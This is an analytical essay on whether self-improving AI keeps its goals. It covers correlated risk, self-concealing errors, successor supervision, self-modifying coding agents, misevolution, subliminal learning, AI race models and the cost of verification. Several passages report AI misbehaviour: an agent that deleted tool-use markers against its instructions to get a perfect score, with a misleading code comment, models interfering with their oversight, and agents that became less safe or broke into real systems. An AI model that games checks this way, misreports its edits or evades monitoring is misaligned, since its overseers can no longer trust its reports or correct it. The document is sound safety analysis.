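Christiano disputed the assumption that each change adds an independent risk. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he observed that ordinary software updates contain many small features and often fail, but they don't fail almost every time, as one would expect if each feature's risk were independent. He thought the failures of many related changes were "highly correlated".

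Suppose engineers divide the work on a new planner into a thousand edits and check them all with the same test suite. A sound suite catches every dangerous edit, but if the suite misses a certain kind of flaw, several edits may fail for the same reason. The main risk is then that the suite has such a gap, and dividing the work into 10,000 smaller edits does not make that more likely.

The table shows the chance of at least one failure. In every case, the first change has a 1% risk of failing. In the last column, either every change fails or none does, because all failures have a single common cause.

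| Number of changes | Independent: 1% each time | Falling slowly: 1%, 1/2%, 1/3%… | Falling quickly: 1%, 0.1%, 0.01%… | Fully shared: one 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 7.2% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 19% | 1.1% | 1% |

Uncertainty about the risk also makes the outcomes of different changes correlated. Suppose the operators think their checks are equally likely to be perfect, so that no change ever fails, or flawed, so that each change has a 1% chance of failing. The average risk per change is 0.5%. If that risk were independent for each change, the goal would have less than a 1% chance of surviving a thousand changes. Its actual chance is about 50%, because it survives whenever the checks are perfect. Compounding an average risk over many changes can therefore give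 a far too pessimistic estimate. But a 50% chance of losing the goal is still terrible, and further successes with flawed checks will not improve those checks.

Common causes of failure also weaken the case for one of Christiano's safeguards, the use of several supervisory systems. He thought an unanticipated situation was unlikely to cause bugs in several of them at once. If three supervisors each miss one dangerous change in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one in a thousand. If they share a weakness, they may all miss the same one in ten. Christiano can expect related changes to fail together and supervisors to fail separately without contradicting himself, but only if developers build the supervisors differently enough.

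Fallenstein's reasons for wanting proof suggest a limit to how much risk different changes can share. A test suite that works for a thousand small edits to one planner may not work for a planner built on a new principle, and the next new principle may expose a different weakness. If so, edits within one design share most of their risk, but each new design adds more. The total risk then depends more on the number of new designs than on the number of edits.

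### Billions of changes or tens

Christiano thought it was misleading to talk about billions of changes, and that even the most extreme case perhaps involves only tens. He argued that bugs are not catastrophic before AI does most of the work of designing AI, and that afterwards a few substantial improvements are enough to make the AI much better at that work. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply its efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8. He considered 30% a relatively small gain for a significant change to software.

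His count stays small even if the total gain is much larger. Fifty-three improvements of 30% each would multiply capability by a million. If an AI spread the same gain over a billion changes, each would improve it by about 0.0000014% on average. A chain of billions must therefore consist mostly of tiny adjustments or of changes that do not increase capability at all. Fallenstein described most of the changes in her example of a self-modifying brain emulation as small. A defender of the 2013 draft also thought that many gains might come from small changes, and wanted a method that would let an AI make them freely without checking everything again.

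Grouping small changes into packages does not by itself remove their risk. If a package contains 100 million edits that each add an independent risk, ten packages are as dangerous as a billion separate changes. Christiano can count packages instead of edits only if the edits share most of their risk or if someone can check each package as a whole. He expected both, and thought that releasing improvements in batches would slow progress only slightly. His figure of tens therefore depends on his views about shared risk and testing, as well as on the arithmetic of growth.

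The two sides also counted changes to different endpoints. Christiano stopped at the point where the AI has become so much better at designing AI that people's earlier work is obsolete. Fallenstein counted to the end of the process. Both counts could be right if there are a few tens of changes before Christiano's endpoint and an enormous number after it.

Christiano's endpoint is the more useful one for developers deciding what to work on, since more capable AI systems can take over the problem from there. But the chance that the original goal survives to the end also depends on the later changes. If the goal has a 99% chance of surviving up to Christiano's endpoint and a 50% chance of surviving after that, its overall chance is just under 50%.

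Stopping the count early is therefore safe only if later AI systems make each change much less risky. Suppose developers oversee ten changes with a risk of one in 1,000 each. The resulting AI makes a hundred more at one in 100,000 each, and its successors make a thousand at one in 10 million each. The stages add about 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, so the total stays near 1.1% even though each stage has ten times as many changes as the last. Keeping the total that low requires the risk of each change to fall a hundredfold from one stage to the next. Better designers might well manage that, but they would also be designing more powerful systems, whose behaviour may be harder to check.

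Even a small number of changes can be dangerous. Fallenstein noted that evolution had made relatively few tweaks to the human brain in the last five million years, and she expected a self-improving AI to change its design much more fundamentally. One of Christiano's ten improvements might introduce a slightly wrong goal that makes no difference until the AI is far more powerful. In that case, developers would have had to get only ten changes right, but the effects of a mistake would appear long after the tenth.

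## Whether a harmful change would be noticed

A mistake in an early improvement can cause damage much later only if nobody finds it first. Developers who notice that a new version has the wrong goal can go back to the old one, at least while they still control the system. Christiano expected them to manage this in most cases. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he worried most about errors that would conceal themselves.

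### Errors that hide themselves

Suppose an engineer makes a mistake while updating the delivery system's planner. If the planner crashes or sends a van to a village that has no clinic, the operators will know within a day. A mistake that affects only 29 February could go unnoticed for years, but the planner would do nothing to hide it.

A self-concealing error is a design error that leads the resulting AI to hide it. Suppose the update makes the planner aim to complete deliveries instead of keeping clinics stocked, and the planner knows that the operators will restore the old version if stock-outs rise. It has a reason to keep the clinics stocked for as long as the operators can replace it. The operators would learn very little from a year of perfect records about what the planner would do once they could no longer replace it.

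Christiano granted that engineers can hardly make changes without introducing bugs, but thought they could probably avoid a bug that leaves the program behaving almost exactly as intended while it starts to optimize something subtly different. A random mistake in the code is far more likely to break the planner than to leave an excellent planner with a different goal.

This is convincing for a simple planner, but less so for a very capable one. A planner that understands its operators would behave well under many different wrong goals, because it would achieve less of almost any goal if they replaced it. The slip then only has to change the goal, because the planner's competence produces the good behaviour. Self-improvement is meant to make the AI more capable, and the more capable it is, the more kinds of error would conceal themselves.

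### What tests can and cannot reach

Christiano expected ordinary empirical methods to give developers relatively high confidence in a change. Bugs turn up in situations that nobody anticipated or tested, but he thought most of them are not dangerous. For example, a flood that the testers never considered might cause the planner to send a van down a closed road, but it is unlikely to give the planner a new goal and a reason to hide it.

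Fallenstein doubted that tests could support the most important claims. She told MIRI that nobody can collect many independent examples to support a claim such as "this AI design won't destroy the world". She wanted proof partly because nobody can simulate in advance how a superintelligence will behave.

Her objection concerns errors that can go unnoticed even when the system hides nothing. For example, if a planner's goal is only for the stock database to show full shelves, testing its behaviour will not reveal that the goal is wrong until a later version can edit the database.

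Christiano could reply that such a planner has no motive to hide what it is doing, so the operators will see the false records and correct it. This works if they can still correct it by then, but not if the new ability that reveals the error also lets the AI resist correction. Whether testing is enough therefore depends partly on how gradually the AI gains power.

### Earlier versions as supervisors

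Christiano also proposed that previous versions of a system could "literally watch their successors operate" and confirm that each change works as intended. The delivery system could keep its current planner, M₁, running beside the new one, M₂. M₁ would check M₂'s schedules, query M₂ for the reasons behind unusual ones, and compare the results with the stock on the shelves. This requires M₂ to be a separate program.

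This kind of supervision works best when the two versions are close in ability. Christiano argued that if a change brings only a small benefit, the original system can easily oversee the improved one from start to finish, by listening to its arguments and evaluating its final product. He expected only a few large improvements, so supervisors would seldom have to judge a system far more capable than they are.

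When each version supervises the next, one mistaken approval can make later checks unreliable. Suppose M₁ wrongly approves M₂, which has a hidden wrong goal, and M₂ then supervises M₃. M₂ has a reason to approve a successor that shares its goal, so the operators can't rely on its report on M₃. They can guard against this by having M₁ check every later version too, but M₁ can check a smaller share of the work as the versions get faster. After Christiano's ten improvements of 30%, the newest planner works about 13.8 times as fast as M₁. If M₁ takes as long to check a schedule as to make one, it can check only about one in fourteen of the newest planner's schedules.

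Checking is often much easier than planning, since anyone can count boxes on a shelf, so M₁ may do better than that. But even a faster M₁ would struggle to check a schedule if the reasons for it depend on ideas M₁ doesn't have. Christiano's several supervisors help only if they don't all lack the same ideas.

He also suggested monitoring the successor's thinking. He presumed that an AI that means to deceive its supervisors would have to calculate when deception is worth the risk, and that someone could monitor this calculation. This is a reasonable hope for software that engineers can read. In a neural network, they would first have to recognize the calculation among billions of numbers, and a network might learn to deceive in certain circumstances without working out each time whether it is worth the risk.

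### Whether AI design has an adversary

Bugs are most troublesome in computer security, where attackers search for improbable inputs that do harm. Christiano's example was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than its allotted space can hold and overwrites neighbouring memory. An accidental overflow usually produces a crash or nonsense. Nobody expects an overflow to rewrite the program in a subtle, purposeful way unless an attacker chose the data. Christiano saw no such attacker in AI design. The closest thing was an AI's drive to maximize its goals. He did not consider this relevantly similar, but said he would be happy to argue about it.

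Christiano thought developers could also keep well away from harmful designs. He accepted that many aligned agents differ only slightly from harmful ones, so a single mistake could turn one into the other. If the planner's code adds a point for every stocked clinic, changing a plus sign to a minus sign produces a planner that tries to empty them. But developers choose what to build, and he wanted designs separated from deceptive ones by a "chasm" of versions that either fail to work or are obviously malignant. Tests would then catch a system drifting towards deception long before it became deceptive.

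Both arguments apply better to a program that people write line by line than to a network they train. Developers of a network choose the training data and the scoring, but the goal emerges from training, so they have less freedom to choose a design with a wide margin for error. Selection by score also searches through many variants and keeps those that do well, including any that do well because of a flaw in the scoring. It can therefore find the kind of weakness an attacker would look for, even without an attacker. Self-modifying agents now exist, so researchers can check whether this happens.

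### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own software. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues used test scores instead of proofs. Their agent is a Python program wrapped around a language model. It can edit the program but not the model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment.

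In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive as long as it still runs and can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system had modified its own code to include better editing tools and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The gains also appeared under conditions that were not used for selection. When both versions ran on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original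 solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 59.5%. The version selected on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original's score.

This supports Christiano's confidence in ordinary testing, since the agent improved without proving anything. It also shows the value of being able to go back. Two of the best version's ancestors scored worse than their parents, but this did no lasting harm because the archive kept the alternatives. Going back may not be possible once a planner has taken over from its predecessor and controls the vans.

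#### A perfect score without the improvement

The same system also produced a change that defeated the test. When its input was very long, Claude sometimes made up a record of running a tool, including a list of passed tests. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this. They scored each version on three tasks. A version that invented no tool use and used real tools throughout would average 2 points, the maximum. The agent's software attached special markers to real tool use, so markers in the model's ordinary text showed that it was imitating a tool call.

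Over 150 rounds, one lineage scored 1.67 by making some real progress on the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes by removing the markers, against its instructions. The check then found nothing, although the problem remained. A comment in the new code described the edit as a switch to a structured format.

The agent could not see the checking code, and Zhang and colleagues report that such cases were more frequent when it could. Nobody designed the search to defeat the check, but it found a way to do so within two steps, which weakens Christiano's claim that AI design has no adversary. A system that selected by score alone would also have chosen this version over the one that had made real progress.

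The change was not concealed in Christiano's sense, however. The edit was in the system's records, where the researchers could compare it with what they had asked for. They found no sign of malicious behaviour in the main experiments. Nor was the result a failed attempt to preserve a goal, because the researchers never asked the agent to judge whether its successor shared its goals, and a fixed procedure outside its control chose which versions would be used to produce new ones.

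#### When the method of improvement changes too

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, fixed code written by people turned each version's test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let the system rewrite that code too. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, one that does tasks and one that modifies the whole program, including itself. This brings the experiment closer to what MIRI had in mind, because a flaw in the part that makes modifications could affect every later change.

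Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times. On a test of predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, the median score rose from 0 to 0.71, although the original agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The researchers then moved the improved systems to a new task, grading answers to mathematics olympiad problems. Within 50 rounds, the transferred systems raised their score from 0 to 0.63, while the original system had a median score of 0 after the same number of rounds. Transferring only the part that makes modifications gave almost the same gain, so the systems had learned something general about improving themselves. The evidence that these gains keep compounding is weaker. After 200 rounds, the transferred systems scored 0.64 and systems that started afresh scored 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

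In one run, the system detected a harmful change without help. A revision had made the paper reviewer too lenient: it accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%, from 61% two versions earlier. The system recorded the fall in a memory it had built, traced it to the previous revision and drafted stricter criteria. It could do this because the mistake lowered the score. A revision that changed the system's goals but not its score would not have appeared in those notes.

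In the main experiments, people set the tests and the rule for choosing parents, and the agents could not edit either. Zhang and colleagues think this restriction helps safety but prevents full self-modification. Their early results suggest that agents could also improve the rule for choosing parents. They kept the final test tasks hidden, but acknowledge that an agent could still game the scores used during the run. They also warn that such systems might eventually change far faster than people can audit them.

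### Safety lost outside the measured task

A change can be harmful without affecting the score if the score measures something else. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies this in agents that update themselves as they work. It examines updates to the model's weights, the agent's memory of past tasks, its tools and the order in which it does things. The paper calls the result misevolution when these updates cause unintended harm.

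Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of software problems three times and write down strategies that had helped. They then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without those notes. Without the notes, it refused 99.4% of the requests and complied successfully with 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4%, complied successfully with 20.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded on the rest. The notes came from ordinary software work. The model's weights had not changed, so deleting the notes should restore the old behaviour.

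Changes to the weights are harder to undo. Absolute-Zero is a training method in which a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested was less safe after this kind of training. They also ran the training themselves for 200 steps, measured safety every ten steps, and found a gradual decline. An agent trained to operate a computer also became less cautious, clicking on phishing websites that it had avoided before the training.

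Another test gave seven leading models a new case after a history of past cases in which certain actions, such as granting a refund, had earned good feedback. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often repeated those actions even when they harmed the customer or the business. In a medical case, Gemini reassured a patient who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Shao and colleagues report that top models made harmful choices in more than 60% of cases. But they wrote the 40 histories by hand, so this figure is not an estimate of how often agents would learn such habits in real use.

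The gradual decline counts against Christiano's chasm, because the models became less safe without passing through a broken or obviously malignant stage. They kept working, and most observers would have seen agents gaining experience. His confidence in testing holds up fairly well here, since standard safety tests detected every one of these losses, though a developer who ran only the coding tests would have missed them.

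None of these agents hid its loss of caution, and none was instructed or equipped to keep its values intact. The experiments therefore don't show whether a capable agent that checked each update against its goals would drift less.

### Traits passed from one model to another

Developers can test a successor model only for faults they think to look for. When an existing model writes training data for the next one, that data might carry a trait that no reader can see. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment and looked for the limits of the effect.

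In the experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and they discard any answer that contains anything else. They then train a student, initially a copy of the same model without those instructions, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names the cat far more often than before, although its training data contained only numbers.

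Nief and colleagues produced the effect with more animals than Cloud's team had reported for openly available models, but found it fragile. They used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small addition to a model and leaving its original weights unchanged. The results depended on the size of the addition, called its rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead, and it did not appear in Llama 3.1.

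It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the student. One student trained under Qwen's usual system prompt answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time when questioned under the same prompt, but only 12.9% of the time with no system prompt. The untrained model answered "wolf" 8.9% of the time.

These limits make subliminal learning an unlikely way for a goal to spread through a long series of models, especially if developers train each one in full. They do not explain why Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4.1 models, which it trained through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains them. The dependence on context also makes the effect harder to detect, because someone who questioned the student without the prompt would have found hardly any trace of the wolf.

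Researchers gave the teachers a harmless preference and measured whether it passed to the students. The result suggests that people sometimes can't make a successor safe by reading its training data. The teachers were not trying to pass anything on, so the result is not evidence that a model can deliberately pass on a goal, or that a model trying to keep its goal would fail.

### How well developers can check their best models

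The experiments so far used small or older systems under close observation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers more capable ones, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that it had missed a severe misalignment affecting either model's behaviour everywhere. It based this judgment on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how it had trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. It also had Claude review the assessment. One limitation it listed is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, which would make good test results less informative.

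Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

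Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions.

The reason for the low rating matters more to Christiano's argument than the rating itself. A model may be safe because it is incapable of doing great harm, or because its developers would notice if it were going to. Self-improvement removes the first protection. Christiano relies on the second, but the reviewers were not convinced that developers would notice.

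The first kind may already be shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more access to the company's data, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research and development.

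Supervision by other AI systems, which Christiano counted on, also has problems. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company told investors in October 2026 that models, including its own, had tried to interfere with the mechanisms that evaluate or oversee them, and that some AI systems assigned to assess other models had misbehaved too. Anthropic warned that misaligned behaviour by the models that write its code and do its research could introduce flaws into the training of future models. It added that its monitoring did not cover every use and might miss subtle cases. This risk is close to the self-concealing error that Christiano described, but Anthropic did not report that such an error had happened.

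Bad behaviour is hard to notice even when the model hides nothing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a batch of transcripts, and the company found the fourth case in August while collecting material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

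None of these models was modifying itself, and Anthropic's investigation found no sign that they had tried to evade oversight. The fourth case dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

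## What caution costs and whether competitors get ahead

Developers who might not notice a harmful change for months can protect themselves by refusing any change they are not confident in, but they give up some capability or speed by doing so. *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* describes the fear that this efficiency loss would be unacceptable, because the "good guys" would proceed cautiously while their competitors raced ahead. Christiano raises the fear to answer it, and his answer depends mostly on the size of the loss.

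Suppose two companies sell delivery planners to the same clinics, and only one of them is careful. The argument then has five steps:

1. A planner keeps its goal through many changes only if its developers are very confident in each one.
2. Few of the changes that would improve the planner can meet that standard.
3. The careful company refuses the rest, or the planner does if it chooses its own successors.
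4. The careless company accepts them and lets its planner's goal change.
5. The careless company's planner becomes more capable and takes over the deliveries.

Fallenstein thought that confidence this high would require something like proof. Even if she was right, a company that refuses unproved changes gives up a lot only if much of the available improvement depends on them. If it can verify ten of the eleven best changes, for example, it loses little by refusing the eleventh.

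The argument holds only if there is also a careless company that is close behind, can make the same changes, and either does not see the danger or accepts it. Some researchers pursue self-improvement with little attention to safety. The magazine Foom reported on a workshop about recursive self-improvement, planned for a leading AI conference in April 2026. The organisers expected more than 500 people but hardly mentioned safety in their proposal. David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the research "unconscionable". Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, agreed that the emphasis on safety could be clearer, but thought the field was at an early stage and wanted to encourage a broad range of methods.

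Finally, a careless company gets ahead only if the risky changes improve its planner on balance, and many would not. When Gao and colleagues let agents accept every change that raised a measured score, nearly half of the accepted changes made the agents worse. A company with stricter tests loses nothing by refusing those changes. Caution holds a company back only when the company refuses good changes because it cannot tell them from bad ones.

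### The delay from releasing changes together

A developer can face fewer risky moments by collecting improvements into a package and installing them all at once. Christiano estimated that waiting until a package adds up to a 30% improvement would slow a developer by less than 25%, "probably much less".

His upper limit is the loss at the end of the wait, just before the careful developer installs the package of improvements. Suppose an AI designs its own improvements and works faster as it becomes more efficient. The careful developer's AI is still working at speed 1, but it would be working at speed 1.3 if the developer had installed the same improvements one by one. It is therefore working at 1/1.3, or 77%, of the speed it could have had, a loss of 23%.

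The average loss is smaller because the two AIs start at the same speed. If speed grows in proportion to efficiency, the AI that installs each improvement immediately needs ln 1.3, or about 0.262, units of time to become 30% more efficient. The AI that waits works at speed 1 throughout, so it needs 0.3 units and is about 13% slower over the whole package.

This delay is small, but it includes only the waiting. Checking the package also takes time, and may not speed up as much as the rest of the work. If building a new version takes six months and checking it takes one, the checks reduce the number of versions per year by a seventh. If AI cuts the building time to one month and checking still takes one, the checks halve it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, warns that each new model arrives sooner than the last, which leaves less time to verify it before it helps build the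 next one. AI can speed up the checks too, but then developers have to trust the AI that does the checking.

Refusing changes could put a careful company much further behind. If it can verify only six of Christiano's ten improvements of 30% and refuses the rest, its planner becomes 1.3⁶, or 4.8, times as efficient, while its rival's becomes 13.8 times as efficient. Christiano didn't estimate this loss. He expected ordinary testing and supervision to provide fairly high confidence, so a careful developer would seldom have to refuse a good change. Developers who need proof would have to refuse more good changes, so their loss would be larger.

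### What formal proof costs

The standard example of a laborious proof is the verification of seL4, a kernel (the central program that controls a computer's hardware). It took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). This much work makes it understandable that Muehlhauser doubted in 2013 that formal verification would scale.

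Fallenstein told MIRI that future AIs would find formal verification much easier, and her forecast has held up well. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that proof suits language models because a small, reliable checker rejects every invalid proof, so a model can make mistakes and try again without anyone reading its work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude agents wrote a machine-checked proof of that theorem in under two weeks. Mathematicians had been collaborating on such a proof since 2024.

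In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, announced a similar result for ordinary software. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes the method. Claude turned existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes, into mathematical specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate tool, Rocq, checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the repaired version correct. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, so ordinary tests had missed it for years.

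The project shows that AI can do a kind of work that was too expensive for most software when Muehlhauser raised his doubt. It does not show that a task the size of seL4 now takes a few weeks. The seL4 proof covers in detail what the kernel does, while the new proofs mostly rule out certain kinds of failure. The new proofs also apply only to single-threaded programs for one type of processor, running in a simulated version of Linux.

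#### Proving that a program works and proving what it wants

Anthropic and Theorem's proofs are about programs, not goals. Fallenstein had expected an AI to prove similar things about its own image-processing code, such as that the code always finishes within a certain number of steps. Claude might prove that a new planner for the delivery system never crashes and never assigns one van to two routes at once. But to prove that the planner still aims to keep clinics in stock, someone would first have to define that aim as a property of the code.

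An experiment with known bugs suggests that having a definition of correct behavior makes bugs much easier to find. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs containing 21 logic bugs, places where software breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude found 8 of the bugs when it tried to argue informally that the code was correct, and all 21 when the researchers also told it which rule each program was supposed to follow. With a more ordinary code review, it found 11 without the rules and 20 with them.

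People can usually state the rules for a file-compression program once they think of them, but they have much more trouble saying what a delivery planner's goal should be in every situation it might bring about. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that even when a program has a specification, its designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. Making proofs easier therefore reduces the work of guarding against crashes and security holes much more than the work of guarding against changes of goal.

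Some proofs are also expensive to produce. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and outside collaborators, proves that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. The operators could use something like it to confirm that the planner sending the vans is the one they approved. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at about 72 times the normal cost per graphics chip. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the bill, which many companies could afford, but proving every reply would make the service uncompetitive. The proof would confirm which model made the schedule but not whether the schedule was good.

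### How far behind a careful developer would fall

Recent measurements of AI progress give a rough idea of what a 23% loss of speed would mean. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

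At that pace, a developer's time horizon grows about tenfold in a year. If a developer is 23% slower, its time horizon grows only 5.9-fold. After twelve months, the slower developer is where its rival was after 9.2 months, just under three months behind. It reaches the tenfold level 3.6 months after its rival.

The table shows the same comparison at other speeds, with both developers starting at 1. In the last row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The careful developer takes 30% longer than its rival for each doubling.

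| Rival's doubling time | Rival after 1 year | Careful developer after 1 year | Rival after 2 years | Careful developer after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 | 2.5 | 10.8 | 6.2 |
| 3.6 months | 10.1 | 5.9 | 102 | 35 |
| 3.6 months at first, then shorter | 14.4 | 7.0 | 1,380 | 113 |

In every row, the careful developer is 2.8 months behind after one year and 5.5 months behind after two. But the same delay leaves a much larger gap in capability when AI improves faster, so it can matter much more. After two years, the rival is ahead by a factor of 1.7 in the first row and 12 in the last.

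#### How much the measurements can support

These figures assume that time horizons are a reasonable measure of who is ahead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR added and removed tasks in early 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

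Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tasks a computer can mark are tidier than real research. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, but OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at only 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That was double its estimate of 23% for March. Naam's objection is a good reason to doubt that a tenfold longer horizon makes a developer tenfold more powerful, but it does not show that a careful developer would fall behind by fewer months.

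Some evidence also supports the accelerating case. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger thezvi, presents its findings at length. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. It attributed most of the increase to AI and saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

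Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown told investors about "compute multipliers" in a video that Willison (2026) transcribed. These are discoveries that let a company train an equally good model with less computing power. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that would have needed 100 units of computing power needs only 25. Multipliers stack, so a company that refuses one also goes without it in every later model.

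#### When a few months matter

If the two delivery companies are ordinary competitors, the careful one loses some contracts by being three months behind. It can catch up later, or sell its planner to clinics that care about reliability. The lag would be decisive only if the first company to reach a certain level could stop the other from ever reaching it, for example by using its AI to disable the other's computers. In that case, even a one-week lag could be decisive.

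Center on Long-Term Risk's *Self-improvement races* says it is unclear whether an AI developer could gain that kind of power from a short lead, but considers the possibility plausible enough to influence what countries do. Fear of a decisive lead can produce a race even if no such lead is possible.

### Why careful developers might stop being careful

The efficiency-loss argument assumes that some developers stay careful and lose to less careful ones. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a different danger, in which competition leads every team to give up caution even though they all understand the risk.

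In the model, each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and its s is the chance that its AI is safe. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, and one with e = 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

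Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader's skill is greater by Δ. The leader's choice of safety then has a limit:

1. If the leader chooses s, the other team can just overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ.
2. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the other team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s.
3. The other team therefore overtakes if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which means that s is greater than Δ/e.
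4. So the highest safety the leader can choose without losing is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1, its AI has a 20% chance of being safe. If enmity is 0.25, the chance rises to 80%. If the teams are equally skilled and have any enmity, safety falls to zero. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger tends to increase when teams know more about each other's skill, and even their own, because a team that knows it is behind has more reason to cut safety to catch up.

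The model is deliberately simple. It assumes a single race in which more safety always means less speed and a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Real developers also answer to customers, courts and their own staff. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, a larger absolute increase than in any other major research area, so the company does not seem to be heading toward zero safety. But the growth picked up after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, which suggests that developers respond more readily to accidents they have seen than to hypothetical ones.

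#### Races between AI systems

Caspar Oesterheld's post for the Center on Long-Term Risk extended the argument to self-improving AI systems. An AI that accepts changes that will probably work has more to choose from than one that insists on a guarantee, so it can improve faster. If several AIs compete, each has a reason to take more risks than it would alone, and the eventual winner may no longer have the goal it started with.

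Oesterheld expected this race to be worse than one between countries, because people in rival countries still want many of the same things, so each might prefer the other's victory to an uncontrolled AI. An AI with human values that faces one with very strange values has less to lose by making a risky change to itself. In Armstrong's model, this corresponds to an enmity close to 1. But Oesterheld also thought AIs might be better than people at communicating and negotiating compromises.

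How much faster the reckless AI improves depends on how useful the extra changes available to it are. If nearly all the useful changes are easy to verify, it gains almost nothing from the others. The argument also assumes that the AIs start close together. One that is already far ahead can be careful and still stay ahead, which is why some people would rather have a careful developer in front than no careful developer at all.

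### Spending a lead on caution

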